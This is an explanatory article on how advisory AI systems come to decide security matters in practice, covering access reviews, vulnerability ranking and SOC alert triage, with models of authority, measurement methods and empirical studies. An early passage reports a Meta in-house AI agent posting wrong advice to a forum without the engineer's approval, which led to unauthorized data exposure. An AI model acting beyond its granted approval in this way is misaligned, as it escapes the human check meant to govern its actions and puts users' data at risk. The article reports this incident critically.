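# AI Advisors with De Facto Security Authority in Organizations

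## What it means for an advisory AI to hold security authority

An advisory AI recommends a decision and leaves a person to make it. In computer security, organizations use such systems to judge which employees should keep access to which data, which known vulnerabilities can be fixed later, and which alarms are false. The organization's rules give the final decision to a person, but when staff accept nearly every recommendation without any check that could have changed the result, the system decides in practice, and its mistakes take effect in the name of the staff who approved them.

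In March 2026, advice from an AI agent led to a security incident at Meta. According to The Information, which saw internal messages and an incident report, a Meta software engineer used an in-house agent (a program that can carry out steps by itself) to analyze a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The agent posted its answer there without the engineer's approval. According to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026), an employee acted on the answer, which was wrong, and for almost two hours staff had access to sensitive company and user data that they were not authorized to see. Meta rated the incident "SEV1", its second-highest severity level.

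Meta confirmed the incident and said that nobody had mishandled user data. Spokesperson Tracy Clayton told The Verge that the agent had only answered a question and that a footer disclaimer marked the post as a bot's. Clayton also said that an engineer who had "known better, or did other checks" would have avoided the problem.

Accounts of the incident differ on details that bear on its cause. Privacy Guides' *Severe Meta Cybersecurity Incident Caused by AI Agent* (2026) identifies the person who followed the advice as the one who had asked the question, while The Verge mentions only "an employee". ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* reports that the exposure lasted over two hours. Knowles (2026), in *Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak*, omits the forum and describes an engineer who put a routine query to the agent. Privacy Guides also relays an employee's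 remark that other security issues made the incident worse, so the bad advice was probably not the whole cause. The accounts agree that the agent was at fault for posting without approval, but that a person with the power to change permissions, not the post itself, changed them.

Amazon had a similar incident at about the same time, an outage on its retail site. It said an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon called the cause unrelated to AI and blamed its own systems for letting a user's error spread too far. But Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that an internal document had first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a run of incidents, and that the reference was gone before the meeting the document was for. Although the outage did not involve a security decision, wrong advice reached a live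 system in the same way, through an authorized person.

### Three kinds of security decision

Many organizations conduct access reviews, which are periodic checks of whether each person still needs the access they hold. In Entra, Microsoft's identity-management product, a reviewer (often a manager) goes through a list of people and approves or denies access for each one. Beside each name, the software shows a recommendation based on sign-in records or a comparison with colleagues, without using a language model. An administrator chooses what happens to anyone the reviewer has not decided on when the review period ends. Microsoft's *Create access reviews for groups and apps* lists four options: leave access unchanged, remove it, approve it, or "Take recommendations". According to Microsoft's *Automate access review management tasks*, the last option applies the software's own recommendation,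 so the software decides whenever the reviewer does not make a decision.

Risk decisions determine which weaknesses, suppliers and exceptions to rules an organization will accept. A large organization usually knows of more software flaws than its staff can repair, so somebody has to rank them. If an AI does the ranking and the team works down from the top, the flaws at the bottom stay open. The organization has then accepted those risks, though nobody signed an acceptance. Security teams normally give a formal policy exception an expiry date, as Zeltser (2026) mentions in *The Security Autonomy Matrix*, but a low ranking has no such date.

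Deciding whether something is an attack and what to shut off falls mostly to the security operations center (SOC), the team that watches an organization's systems for attacks and responds to them. Detection software sends the SOC a stream of alerts, and analysts carry out alert triage, which means deciding whether an alert is a real attack and how urgent it is. Microsoft offers an agent that does this for phishing reports and, in preview, for some cloud and identity alerts. The agent starts as soon as a supported alert appears. It closes alerts it judges to be false alarms and leaves incidents it judges malicious open for an analyst. The organization has formally handed over to the agent only the decision to dismiss an alert. Analysts can still reopen a closed alert, but they have to look for it first.

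### Formal and real authority

Formal authority is the right to decide under an organization's rules, while real authority is effective control over decisions, whoever holds that right. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole drew this distinction in 1997, and *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies it to AI decision support. Suppose a chief executive signs every contract the purchasing department puts forward because only the department has read the bids. The executive has formal authority over purchasing, but the department has real authority. On this account, real authority goes to whoever controls information and initiative, so an AI system that chooses the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire it while managers keep the right to approve decisions.

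Labels for AI autonomy tend to describe only formal authority. Zeltser sorts security AI into five levels, and at the "Advisory" level the AI recommends and drafts while a person performs every action. Meta's agent fits that level well, apart from the unapproved post. A manager can learn from the label who performs the action, but not whether that person had any reason to act beyond the AI's recommendation.

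The record can mislead in the same way. Microsoft ran a preview of an Access Review Agent until early 2026, then withdrew it. A scoring mechanism recommended whether to approve or deny access, a language model wrote a short justification, and the reviewer gave the final answer in a chat. The system filed that answer under the reviewer's identity. An auditor who read only the decisions would find a human choice on every line, however little the human had done. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) offers a stricter test, written for research teams, that works equally well here. Under this test, approval has substance only if the approver can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks, and has real power to override or escalate. According to the paper, adding explanations or confidence scores is not enough, because these have not reliably improved how well people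 and AI perform together.

Within one team, real authority can also vary from one verdict to another. Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, built an AI assistant for a university SOC and compared its drafts with the reports that six experienced analysts filed on 108 tickets. The analysts kept at least part of the AI's text on 91% of the tickets but its verdict on only 67%, so they made many of the decisions themselves. Of the 40 alerts that the AI called uncertain, they closed 26 as benign. Fifteen of those came from a single detection rule for a type of network tunnel. The analysts knew that students at the university commonly set up such tunnels, but the AI had no way to look this up.

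By contrast, the published counts imply that the analysts overrode none of the AI's 38 "benign" verdicts. Of the 72 verdicts they kept, 12 were "uncertain" and at most 22 were "malicious", so at least 38 were "benign". All 38 may have been correct, but any wrong one would mean a missed attack. Nobody reinvestigated the tickets independently, and the analysts chose which alerts to give the assistant.

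### Why advice turns into authority

Automation bias is psychologists' term for a person's tendency to follow an automated system's output and discount evidence against it. It leads to errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice, as the employee at Meta did, and errors of omission, in which a person misses something because the system did not flag it. An analyst can miss an attack either way, by closing a ticket after reading a wrong "benign" verdict (commission) or by never opening an alert because nothing drew attention to it (omission). Work on language models often uses a broader term, overreliance, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) defines as relying on a model beyond its warranted capabilities.

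SOC staff know about the danger. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organizations, all with some experience of language models. SOC staff usually complain about false alarms, but as these practitioners delegated more to the models, their worry shifted toward attacks that over-reliance would let through. Most of them rejected language models for core decisions such as detection and incident analysis. They were also strongly willing to adopt the technology, and described competitive pressure that left them few alternatives.

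Awareness does not help much with the volume of work. Analysts face more alerts than they can examine properly, and many of the alerts are false. Access reviews had the same problem before AI. *The Microsoft Entra agent for smarter access governance* (Bawa, 2025) describes reviewers who get long lists with little context and rubber-stamp them. The description is not neutral, because Bawa was promoting Microsoft's remedy. If it is even roughly right, though, the human judgment that an AI is supposed to support was often already missing, and the AI's recommendation fills that unacknowledged gap.

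Time pressure adds to this because an analyst who repeats the AI's investigation loses the time it saved. Banstola and colleagues estimate that their assistant cut ticket-handling time by 30 to 50% for its heaviest users, compared with the analysts' own recollection of manual work. The team made the evidence quick to verify by attaching screenshots of each source the assistant consulted. Analysts had used the assistant on three tickets in the roughly four weeks before this change, and they used it on 105 afterward. The screenshots let an analyst confirm that a lookup returned what the draft reports, but they don't help with a lookup that the AI should have run and didn't.

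An AI's good record discourages people from checking its verdicts. Suppose an AI is wrong once in 200 cases and a reviewer handles 40 cases a day. A reviewer who checks carefully would find one error in a working week and confirm the AI's verdict 199 times. Most reviewers and their managers will conclude that checking is a waste of time. The problem is worse in triage because most alerts are benign. A system that labeled every alert "benign" would also build up an impressive record, but it would miss every real threat.

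Reviewers also face pressure not to disagree with the AI, because disagreeing takes extra work and can expose them to blame. An analyst who changes a verdict in Microsoft's triage agent is shown a field for the reason, while accepting the verdict requires no explanation. A reviewer who overrides the AI and turns out to be wrong has made a visible mistake alone. The evidence for this last pressure is thinner than for the others. Meta's statement shows that following the AI doesn't reliably protect people from blame, and the university analysts changed the verdict on a third of their tickets.

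However, of the 36 verdicts that the analysts changed, 34 moved toward less alarm and two toward more. Local knowledge explains many of these changes, but lowering an alarm also ends the work on a ticket, while raising one creates work and has to be justified to colleagues. If the same pattern holds elsewhere, reviewers will correct an AI that overstates threats far more readily than one that understates them.

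These pressures can shrink the share of recommendations that anyone seriously examines, week by week, without a manager deciding anything or the organization's rules changing.

### How widely security teams use AI

The SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training and research organization, surveyed 536 security and IT practitioners for *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026), published in July 2026. The report gives four relevant figures, each measuring something fairly narrow.

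| Share | What it measures | Share in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 78% | Active use of AI as part of cybersecurity strategy | 50% |
| 63% | Practitioners who report significant shortcomings when AI detects or responds to threats | 45% |
| 41% | Organizations that use generative AI for security tasks under strict policy | not given |
| 39% | Organizations where such use is informal, with no policy | not given |

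The survey covered only organizations that were already using AI or planning to, so the 78% does not describe organizations in general. Nor does it indicate deep use. Among the users, 27% call their deployment mature and part of daily operations, 11% call it mission-critical, and 7% say it runs with very little oversight. The same report also gives 78% as the share of organizations that saw confirmed or suspected AI-enabled attacks, and the two figures are easy to confuse. The 63% is the share of people who have seen serious failures, not an error rate. The two policy figures cover only generative AI.

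The survey's neutrality is open to question because the 14 sponsors listed by the SANS Institute (2026) include Microsoft, Google and other companies that sell security products. But the sponsors had little to gain from the less flattering answers. About two-thirds of practitioners said AI guidance had sent their team in the wrong direction at least once in the past year, and 9% said this had happened more than 20 times. A separate SANS poll of SOCs had similar findings on governance. According to Elastic's *2026 SANS SOC Survey* (2026), a vendor's summary of the poll, 79% of SOCs use AI tools and 36% have built them into a defined workflow.

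Some practitioners are already willing to let AI make security decisions alone. Without human interaction, 40% were confident in AI to rank vulnerabilities, 37% to triage alerts, and 30% to confirm a real threat. Few of their organizations collect the numbers that would justify that confidence. Bromiley found that 45% judge their AI by time and cost savings, while only 25% track recall, the share of real threats that the AI caught. A SOC that accepts "benign" verdicts without measuring recall has no metric that would show if the AI began to miss attacks.

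## Checking whether the AI already decides

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models the distinction between formal and real authority, and an organization can use the model to estimate how much its AI decides. In the model, a boss has the right to choose among several projects and a subordinate recommends one. At first neither knows what the projects are worth. The boss finds out with probability E, which rises with her effort, and the subordinate finds out with probability e. If the boss is informed, she picks the project she prefers, whatever he recommended. If she is not, she accepts his recommendation, because some projects would do serious harm and she can't tell which. The subordinate has real authority when he is informed and she is not, which happens with probability (1 − E) × e.

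Suppose analysts in a SOC investigate 10% of alerts themselves and the AI gives a verdict on 95%. The AI then effectively decides 0.9 × 0.95, or about 86% of alerts, even if an analyst closes every ticket. The analysts decide 10%. The remaining 4.5% get neither an investigation nor a verdict. The boss in Aghion and Tirole's model would do nothing in that situation, but an open alert or an unreviewed access right remains in place, so the outcome depends on the software's default setting.

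Multiplying the two figures assumes that they are independent, and they probably aren't, since analysts have more reason to investigate an alert that has no verdict. The error hardly matters in this example because the true share must lie between 85% and 90%. If both figures were 50%, the true share could be anything from zero to 50%. An organization with good logs can instead count the alerts that received a verdict but no investigation.

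The model also helps explain why E tends to be low. If the best project is worth B to the boss and the subordinate's favorite is worth αB on average, the boss gains (1 − αe)B by being informed. With e at 0.95 and α at 0.8, that is 24% of B. With α at 0.99 it is only 6%, so she will spend her time elsewhere. Nobody in a SOC knows α exactly, and undiscovered attacks that the AI missed make it look higher than it is. Aghion and Tirole add that a boss with many subordinates loses control because she has less time for each, and that she is more likely to rubber-stamp a proposal when the decision is urgent. Both conditions are normal in alert triage.

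### Where an AI differs from a subordinate

The analogy with an AI is loose in several places. Aghion and Tirole's subordinate learns either everything or nothing, and admits it when he has learned nothing. But an AI can give a confident verdict on a case it has misread. In the SOC example, e is therefore the share of alerts on which the AI gives a verdict, right or wrong, and the 86% includes its mistakes.

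The boss's risk in the model comes from conflict with the subordinate's own interests, such as a project that would help his career. An AI's advice, however, may be bad simply because the AI lacked a piece of data. This difference matters little for the arithmetic, since α can stand for a loss from either cause.

A bigger difference is that an AI produces the same verdicts however closely anyone watches it. Aghion and Tirole conclude that a firm does best when its bosses are somewhat overloaded, because a subordinate works harder when the boss interferes less. An organization that stops checking its AI saves the analysts' time but doesn't get the extra initiative that might justify losing control over a human subordinate.

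Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) adapt the model in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, where an employer has both an employee and an AI and must decide which gets the final say. The employee can put effort into studying the options. That effort adds less when the AI is better, so the employee puts in less, and less still if the AI has the final say. Athey and colleagues call this the temptation to "fall asleep at the wheel".

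In one of their examples, the employee and the employer want the same thing, and without an AI the employee always finds the best option. An AI that finds it half the time halves the employee's effort, and the chance that either of them finds it drops to 75%, whichever has the final say. In this example, only a perfect AI does as well as no AI. The result depends on how sharply effort responds to the AI, which is assumed rather than measured, but it shows that a fairly good adviser can leave an organization worse off.

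Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who can do a task by hand, give it to an AI and check the output, or use the AI's output unchecked. The benefit of checking is proportional to the AI's error rate, so it shrinks as the AI improves, while the effort of checking stays the same. A perfectly rational worker may therefore stop checking, even without automation bias. The change can be abrupt, because a small difference in the worker's skill at spotting errors can lead them to switch from one way of working to another.

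If real reviewers behave like this, a measurement made before an AI upgrade may be worthless after it. Reviewers' habits also change without an upgrade. *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) describes a simulated SOC where analysts at first verified every suggestion by hand and later intervened only when they thought it necessary. The paper presents this as growing trust in an accurate assistant. In the model's terms, E fell, and a check in the first week would have missed the drop.

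### What to list and what to count

The check starts with a list of every decision the AI is involved in, including those on which it gives no verdict. A system that orders the queue influences which cases people see, and a summary that omits a fact can settle a case before the reviewer starts. An override rate can't capture this influence because the reviewer has no verdict to override, so each of the AI's roles needs a separate count.

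| What the AI does | What to count in the logs |
|---|---|
| Gives a verdict | Verdicts that took effect although nobody opened the evidence |
| Ranks a queue | Low-ranked cases that somebody opened anyway |
| Writes a summary | Cases in which the reader opened the records behind it |
| Supplies the default | Cases that nobody decided before the deadline |

The next step is to find out who can override the AI in each case. The policy may name someone who lacks the software permission to do so, or who sees the case only after the verdict has taken effect. If nobody can reject a verdict in time, the AI has more than real authority, and measuring overrides is of little use.

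For decisions that someone can override, the logs should show the override rate, the time per decision, and how often the reviewer opened the underlying evidence. The override rate needs to be split by type of verdict, because the university analysts studied by Banstola and colleagues overrode many verdicts but apparently no "benign" ones. It also needs to be split by person, because a few analysts accounted for most of the tickets in that study, and an average would mostly have reflected their decisions.

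Time per decision is a rough measure. Banstola and colleagues warn that their timings include work on other alerts, handovers and tickets left open between shifts, so a long interval doesn't show how closely the analyst looked at the alert. Short intervals are more informative, because an analyst who closed a ticket eight seconds after first seeing it didn't investigate it.

Similarly, a record that a reviewer opened a sign-in log doesn't prove they read it, but a reviewer who never opened it can't have checked it. The exception is a system that puts the evidence inside its own report, as the university's assistant did with screenshots. A reviewer can then read all the evidence without opening anything else, so the record won't show whether they read it.

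Microsoft's Access Review Agent, the preview product that recommended whether people should keep their access, is a useful case for this procedure. Microsoft based each recommendation on signals such as whether the person had signed in, left their job or recently changed roles, and how similar they were to others with the same access. The final decision stayed with managers, group owners or other named reviewers.

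Two details in the documentation affect how much those reviewers could really decide. The agent's written justification could include information that reviewers had no access to outside the review, so a reviewer who doubted it could ask the agent but couldn't look it up. In recurring reviews, the agent also used earlier decisions as a signal. If a manager had approved someone's access last time because the agent recommended it, that approval could support the agent's next recommendation, and the manager and the agent would appear to agree.

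Aghion and Tirole suggest measuring real authority by counting how often a boss overrules subordinates, but warn that a subordinate who expects a refusal won't make the proposal. An AI that draws on its reviewers' past answers can likewise avoid recommendations they would reject, so a low override rate may mean that the AI follows the reviewers.

Microsoft's tools do record overrides. An administrator can ask Security Copilot, the company's AI assistant for security staff, which access review decisions overrode AI-suggested actions, and Microsoft kept that query in its documentation after it withdrew its access review agent. Microsoft says the assistant can also find reviewers who made no decision, which helps show how many outcomes are left to the default. Ordinary access reviews still produce recommendations that can be compared with reviewers' decisions. In one type, according to *Microsoft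 Entra Documentation Changes* (2026), a log of edits to the product's manuals, the software recommends approval if the person has signed in during the past 30 days and denial otherwise. During the preview, the agent's recommendation could differ from the one on the ordinary review page, so a record of overrides has to state which recommendation the reviewer saw.

### Why agreement misleads

A list of overrides doesn't show whether the reviewers were right to make them. Two teams might each receive the same 1,000 yes-or-no verdicts, of which 950 are right and 50 are wrong.

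| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts accepted | 940 | 905 |
| Wrong verdicts accepted | 10 | 45 |
| Right verdicts overridden | 10 | 45 |
| Wrong verdicts overridden | 40 | 5 |
| Agreement with the AI | 95% | 95% |
| Wrong final decisions | 20 | 90 |

Both teams agree with the AI 95% of the time, but Team A catches 40 of the 50 errors and Team B catches only five. Team B would have caught two or three by overriding 50 verdicts at random. It also overturns 45 correct verdicts, so it ends with 90 wrong decisions, compared with 50 for the AI alone. A manager who sees only the agreement rate can't tell the teams apart, and asking Team B to override more often may lead to more wrong decisions.

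*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that produced something close to Team B's pattern. In it, 240 people judged used-car prices with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. They overrode roughly 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the right advice, so they were only slightly better than chance at choosing which advice to reject. About two-thirds of their overrides rejected correct advice, even though their overall override rate of 30.5% looks like healthy skepticism.

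The same experiment shows how changing the screen design can raise the agreement rate without improving anyone's judgment. Some participants saw two separate assessments, one based on the car's photographs and the other on its specifications. They followed the AI more when the two matched, although Mishra and colleagues had arranged the cases so that the AI was right equally often either way. A SOC that saw overrides fall after a similar redesign might wrongly conclude that its analysts had learned when to trust the AI.

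To fill in a table like the one above, an organization needs to know which verdicts were wrong, and ordinary logs don't record that. It has to have a sample independently rechecked or place test cases with known answers, called seeded cases, among the real ones.

### The decide-first trial

Even when the correct answers are known, a reviewer's agreement with the AI doesn't show what the reviewer would have decided alone. An analyst who independently reaches the AI's conclusion has not given up any authority. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) makes the general point that when a person's first judgment already matches the advice, nobody can tell whether the person relied on it. The informative cases are those where the two differ.

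A decide-first trial finds those cases. The organizer picks cases with known answers and hides the AI's verdicts. The reviewer records a judgment on each case, then sees the AI's verdict and makes a final decision. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on reliance and found that 20 used some form of this sequence. Deciding first can also be a permanent safeguard in daily work, but a trial needs only a limited set of cases.

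The simplest result is the switch fraction, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines as the number of decisions a person changed to match the AI, divided by the number on which they first disagreed. By itself it has the same weakness as the agreement rate. Raees and Papangelis point out that it ignores whether the advice was correct, so the organizer should calculate it twice:

- Among cases where the reviewer was right at first and the verdict was wrong, the share who switched measures the harm the AI did by persuasion.
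- Among cases where the reviewer was wrong at first and the verdict was right, the share who switched measures the help that reviewers accepted.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) provides comparison figures from ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting fake videos. People who first disagreed with the AI switched in 34% of cases when it was right and about 20% when it was wrong, so they mostly kept their own opinion, even when the AI was right. An organization can't simply apply such rates to its own analysts, because none of the tasks was a security task, and the participants were lay people in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed.

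When a security judgment is a matter of degree, such as how urgent an alert is, the organizer can measure how far the reviewer moved toward the AI's answer. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) did this with pathology experts, who gave an estimate before and after seeing an AI's. On average they moved about halfway. They appeared to move further under time pressure, so a trial without realistic time limits will probably understate the AI's influence. An expert who moves halfway has partly deferred to the AI, a possibility that Aghion and Tirole's all-or-nothing model leaves out.

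Wrong verdicts from the AI are also scarce. If the AI errs in 5% of cases, a trial of 1,000 cases contains only 50 errors, and reviewers will have judged some of those wrongly themselves. Even if all 50 counted and reviewers switched on 10, the true switching rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 33%. The organizer can add known errors from the past, but reviewers who notice an unusual number of bad verdicts will become more careful than they are at work.

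*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) cites earlier research in which people were less likely to follow incorrect AI advice if they had already made their own decision, as reviewers do in the trial. In daily work, most reviewers see the verdict first and may never form a separate judgment, so a low switch rate in the trial doesn't prove that they normally resist wrong verdicts. To estimate the difference, the organizer can randomly assign reviewers to two groups and give both the same cases, but show one group the verdict from the start. If that group accepts many more of the wrong verdicts, its reviewers are capable of catching errors that they miss when they see the verdict first.

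## How AI advice goes wrong on access, risk and incidents

When reviewers don't examine the AI's verdicts, the organization acts on the AI's mistakes. The harmful mistakes mostly make things look safer than they are, as when the AI calls an attack benign or approves a permission broader than anyone intended. Their causes differ because the AI relies on logs for incidents, a written request for access decisions and a scanning tool's report for risk ratings.

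### Incidents: a search that finds nothing

An alert that the AI closes as benign may never get another look. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) tested how often an AI dismisses alerts caused by an attack in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*. They replayed four days of recorded network and system activity that included a multi-stage attack. The AI received one alert at a time, searched the records itself, and then dismissed the alert or escalated it to an analyst. Of the 1,247 alerts, 225 came from the attack.

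The test compared five common ways of organizing such an investigation, all using GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. The simplest made at most three searches and then decided. Others chose each search based on the last result, took a majority vote of three investigations, or reviewed their own decision before finalizing it. The simplest did best but still dismissed 40.4% of the attack alerts, while the worst dismissed 70.2%. Newer models may well do better.

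An AI that gets an alert about a failed web request might search for other activity from the same address. If it picks the wrong time window or search term, the search can return no records even if there was other activity. The AI tended to treat an empty result as a sign that nothing else had happened, and closed the alert. This had a large effect on attack alerts in the three approaches below.

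| How the AI investigated | Attacks dismissed when no search found records | Attacks dismissed when at least one did |
|---|---|---|
| Up to three searches, then a decision | 80.0% | 27.6% |
| Each search chosen from the last result | 98.6% | 30.3% |
| Review of its own decision at the end | 96.2% | 37.6% |

On benign alerts, by contrast, an empty search changed the dismissal rate by at most 2.8 percentage points, so the habit of dismissing alerts after an empty search looks sensible most of the time. Across all five approaches, investigations that found no records produced 937 correct dismissals and 211 missed attacks.

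The AI's dismissals would look even more accurate in a working SOC. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from one large environment where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real attack, compared with 18% in this test. At that rate, an AI that missed 40% of attacks would still be right in more than 99.99% of its dismissals.

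Empty searches account for about a third of the 602 missed attacks, and self-review caused some of the others. The approach that wrote and answered its own checking questions changed 157 decisions, 132 of which had been correct. It had escalated 121 attack alerts before the check and only 67 after it. Another approach corrected 16 wrong decisions on review but changed 79 correct ones to wrong ones, usually without retrieving any new record.

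Tsegai and colleagues then built a system, AIDA, which missed 3.1% of the attack alerts using the same model and records. One component plans the searches and proposes a verdict. A second challenges that verdict without seeing the reasoning behind it, and a third decides or asks for more evidence. AIDA records a search that finds nothing as a gap in the investigation. It closes an alert only if it has positive evidence of a harmless cause or its search was complete enough to justify closing. It sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5 to 14.0% for the other approaches, and about 95% of the alerts it sent were real attacks.

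The system seems to have caught attacks mainly because of its rules for searching and for closing an alert, and probably not because of the debate between its components. The final component overturned 31 proposed verdicts, all on false alarms. In a smaller test with 300 alerts, the first component alone caught the same share of attacks as the full system while processing less than a fifth as much text. An organization could adopt the rules without the rest of the system.

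There is also reason to doubt the 3.1%. Two detection rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the benign alerts in the sample. A SOC that escalated everything from those two rules would have caught 98% of the attack alerts with no false alarms and no AI. The other five attack alerts came from other rules or stages, including the more advanced parts of the attack. AIDA missed four of them: all three about service scanning and one of the two about a user gaining higher privileges. Five alerts are too few to give a rate, but they show that the 3.1% mostly reflects performance on alerts from the two rules.

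AIDA performed well in a second scenario with different attacks, missing one of 20 attack alerts. When investigating that alert, AIDA searched for a web address that the attacker had tried only once while sweeping through many. The search returned only the original alert, and all three components agreed to dismiss it.

Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026), in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, found an even larger effect from letting a model look things up. They gave four small language models an invented alert that read only "Suspicious behaviour", plus a summary of network activity. The underlying logs came from either a password-guessing attack on a web server or a quiet period. None of the models identified the attack in 100 runs each.

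The researchers then put the same models into a fixed workflow. The model chose from prepared database queries, could also write its own, and searched the text logs for keywords. It then summarized the results and either gave a verdict or repeated the steps. The models identified the attack this way in 81 to 100% of runs, or 93% on average. The logs contained obvious evidence of the attack, with 286 failed logins for one user.

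The workflow retrieved log entries that the bare models never saw. Help Net Security's *What researchers learned about building an LLM security workflow* overlooks this when it presents the results as the difference between useless and accurate output from the same model on the same data. The bare models also weren't mostly wrong. The published counts show that two answered "uncertain" about the attack in at least 99 of 100 runs and a third did so in 65, which is a reasonable answer to a vague alert. Only Google's Gemma called the attack benign every time, and it gave the quiet period the same verdict every time too. Eilertsen and colleagues nevertheless write that all the bare models called the attack benign.

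GPT-5-mini caught the attack in all 100 runs, but it also labeled the harmless quiet period "uncertain" in all 100, so an analyst would still have to look at everything. The runs covered only one attack and one quiet period, so they measure how consistent a model is on one case and provide little evidence about other attacks. Limited evidence is a general weakness of the field. Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 core studies of AI alert screening and found that only a small subset had evidence from working SOCs.

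### Access: a condition that goes missing

*Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (Groschupp, Lain and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on access requests from phone apps, not in workplaces. Each of 307 people wrote a short statement of their privacy preferences and then decided whether apps could use things like the camera, contacts or location, for a total of 14,682 decisions. Six models that had not seen the statements matched the majority's choice on 75 to 86% of the tasks.

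Majority agreement is a weak standard, since people often grant more access than they should. In six of the tasks, the right answer was clearer because the app didn't need the access. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 refused all six, the majority of participants refused four, and Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3 refused only three. Groschupp and colleagues found that some models granted access when the reason sounded plausible, for example that a booking app is a location-based service and so needs the user's location. Workplace requests usually include a written reason too, and an AI that can't verify it may judge it by how convincing it sounds.

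The models could also pick up their users' leniency. When a Mistral model was given each person's privacy statement, it agreed with that person slightly more often overall. But among clearly unneeded requests, the share that it allowed even though the person had refused them doubled from 4.4% to 8.8%. An access review agent that learns from managers' past approvals, as Microsoft's did, could also become too lenient if those managers had approved too much.

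A wrong verdict affects one request, whereas a wrong rule affects every request that matches it. Many organizations now write their access rules as code, in languages such as Rego and Cedar, and engineers ask language models to produce that code from a description in plain English. Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *RAISE*, give an example of how this fails. A company wants finance managers to issue payments only during business hours, and only for approved invoices, except that requests from the corporate network don't need an approved invoice. A natural way to write this in Cedar is with two rules:

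- Allow the payment if the person is a finance manager, it is business hours, and the invoice is approved.
- Allow the payment if the person is a finance manager on the corporate network.

Cedar grants a request if any "allow" rule matches and no "forbid" rule does. The second rule doesn't mention business hours, so it lifts that limit along with the approval requirement. Write F for finance manager, H for business hours, A for approved invoice and N for corporate network. The company wanted

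F and H and (A or N)

but the code grants

(F and H and A) or (F and N).

The difference is that a finance manager on the corporate network can pay any invoice outside business hours, such as at three in the morning.

Excess access is hard to notice because the code is valid, each rule looks sensible by itself, and every payment that should go through still does. Users don't report having too much access. Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026) point out in *AutoCedar* that automated bug-finding rarely helps either. A memory error can crash a program, but one user's ability to read another's records is a fault only if it wasn't intended, and the code doesn't state what was intended.

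Zhou and colleagues gave two recent models 375 requirements of this kind, with one attempt at each. GPT-6 Astra wrote valid code for 98% and Claude Opus 5 for all of them, but only 34% and 31% of the policies, respectively, passed every check of what they should allow and forbid. The models mainly erred by granting too much access, failing 36% and 40% of the checks for excessive access, compared with 20% and 12% of the checks for access that was too narrow.

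Those rates may overstate the problem because the checks themselves can be wrong. They came from AutoCedar, a tool Vatsa and colleagues developed at the same university, and in a separate test its checks misstated the intended policy in 19 of 197 completed cases. In that test a different model, GPT-6-Luna, working without the tool, failed to match the intended policy on 34% of 200 requirements. The two test sets differ, so neither gives a general error rate, but the error rates on both are far too high to justify deploying such code just because it compiles.

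AutoCedar raised the share of correct policies to 89%. It breaks the requirement into small statements, has a person or another model approve each one, and then proves mathematically that the code satisfies them. All 19 of its wrong policies passed that proof because the statements themselves misread the requirement. In 17 of the 19 cases, they required access that the intended policy denied.

In one of the tool's examples, a musician shares an album online and wants to let band members download it. If the software records "band member" as a role, members of any band can download the album. Similarly, a company rule that lets managers read performance reviews can open every employee's review to every manager, unless the code also checks who reports to whom.

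AI-written Rego code has similar faults. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, asked a Claude model to translate written rules directly into Rego. The code limited people to their own records in two of the five cases that required it, included a condition on a record's status, such as "pending", in five of nine, and included an explicit prohibition in three of eight. These samples are tiny. A process that first extracted each part of the rule and afterward checked for these conditions got 21 of the same 22 right, though it also generated the tests that it had to pass.

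A missing prohibition may cause no harm for a long time, because most such systems deny anything that no rule allows. The damage comes when somebody adds a broader permission that the prohibition should have limited. Gupta also said in SecurityWeek's article *Silent Drift* that models often drop time limits and approval steps, so that temporary access becomes permanent, and that an organization could accumulate thousands of slightly flawed policies. The article relies on Gupta's account, so it isn't independent support for the paper.

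### Risk: an assurance that nobody checks

Before an organization can accept a risk, someone has to determine whether the weakness exists. Language models now help by reading the code alongside a report from a static analyzer, a tool that examines code without running it. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested what happens when that report is wrong.

The study tested eleven model configurations on 916 pairs of functions (self-contained pieces of a program) from real software. Each pair had a vulnerable version and a repaired one, with notes attached like those an analyzer produces. Some notes were true. Others gave a false assurance, for instance that line 12 checks a value before the program uses it, when line 12 does something else. A third kind raised a false alarm about a missing check. The model also received the code, which was enough to refute either kind of false note.

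False assurances lowered the accuracy of several models. DeepSeek's chat model identified 75% of the vulnerable functions when it had true notes and 64% when it had false assurances about the same operations. In a later round, four of seven models lost between 13 and 19 percentage points. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy. On repaired functions, they raised the DeepSeek model's accuracy from 67% to 79%, apparently because the alarm prompted it to look for the supposedly missing check, which it found. In their written answers, the models disputed false alarms far more often than false assurances.

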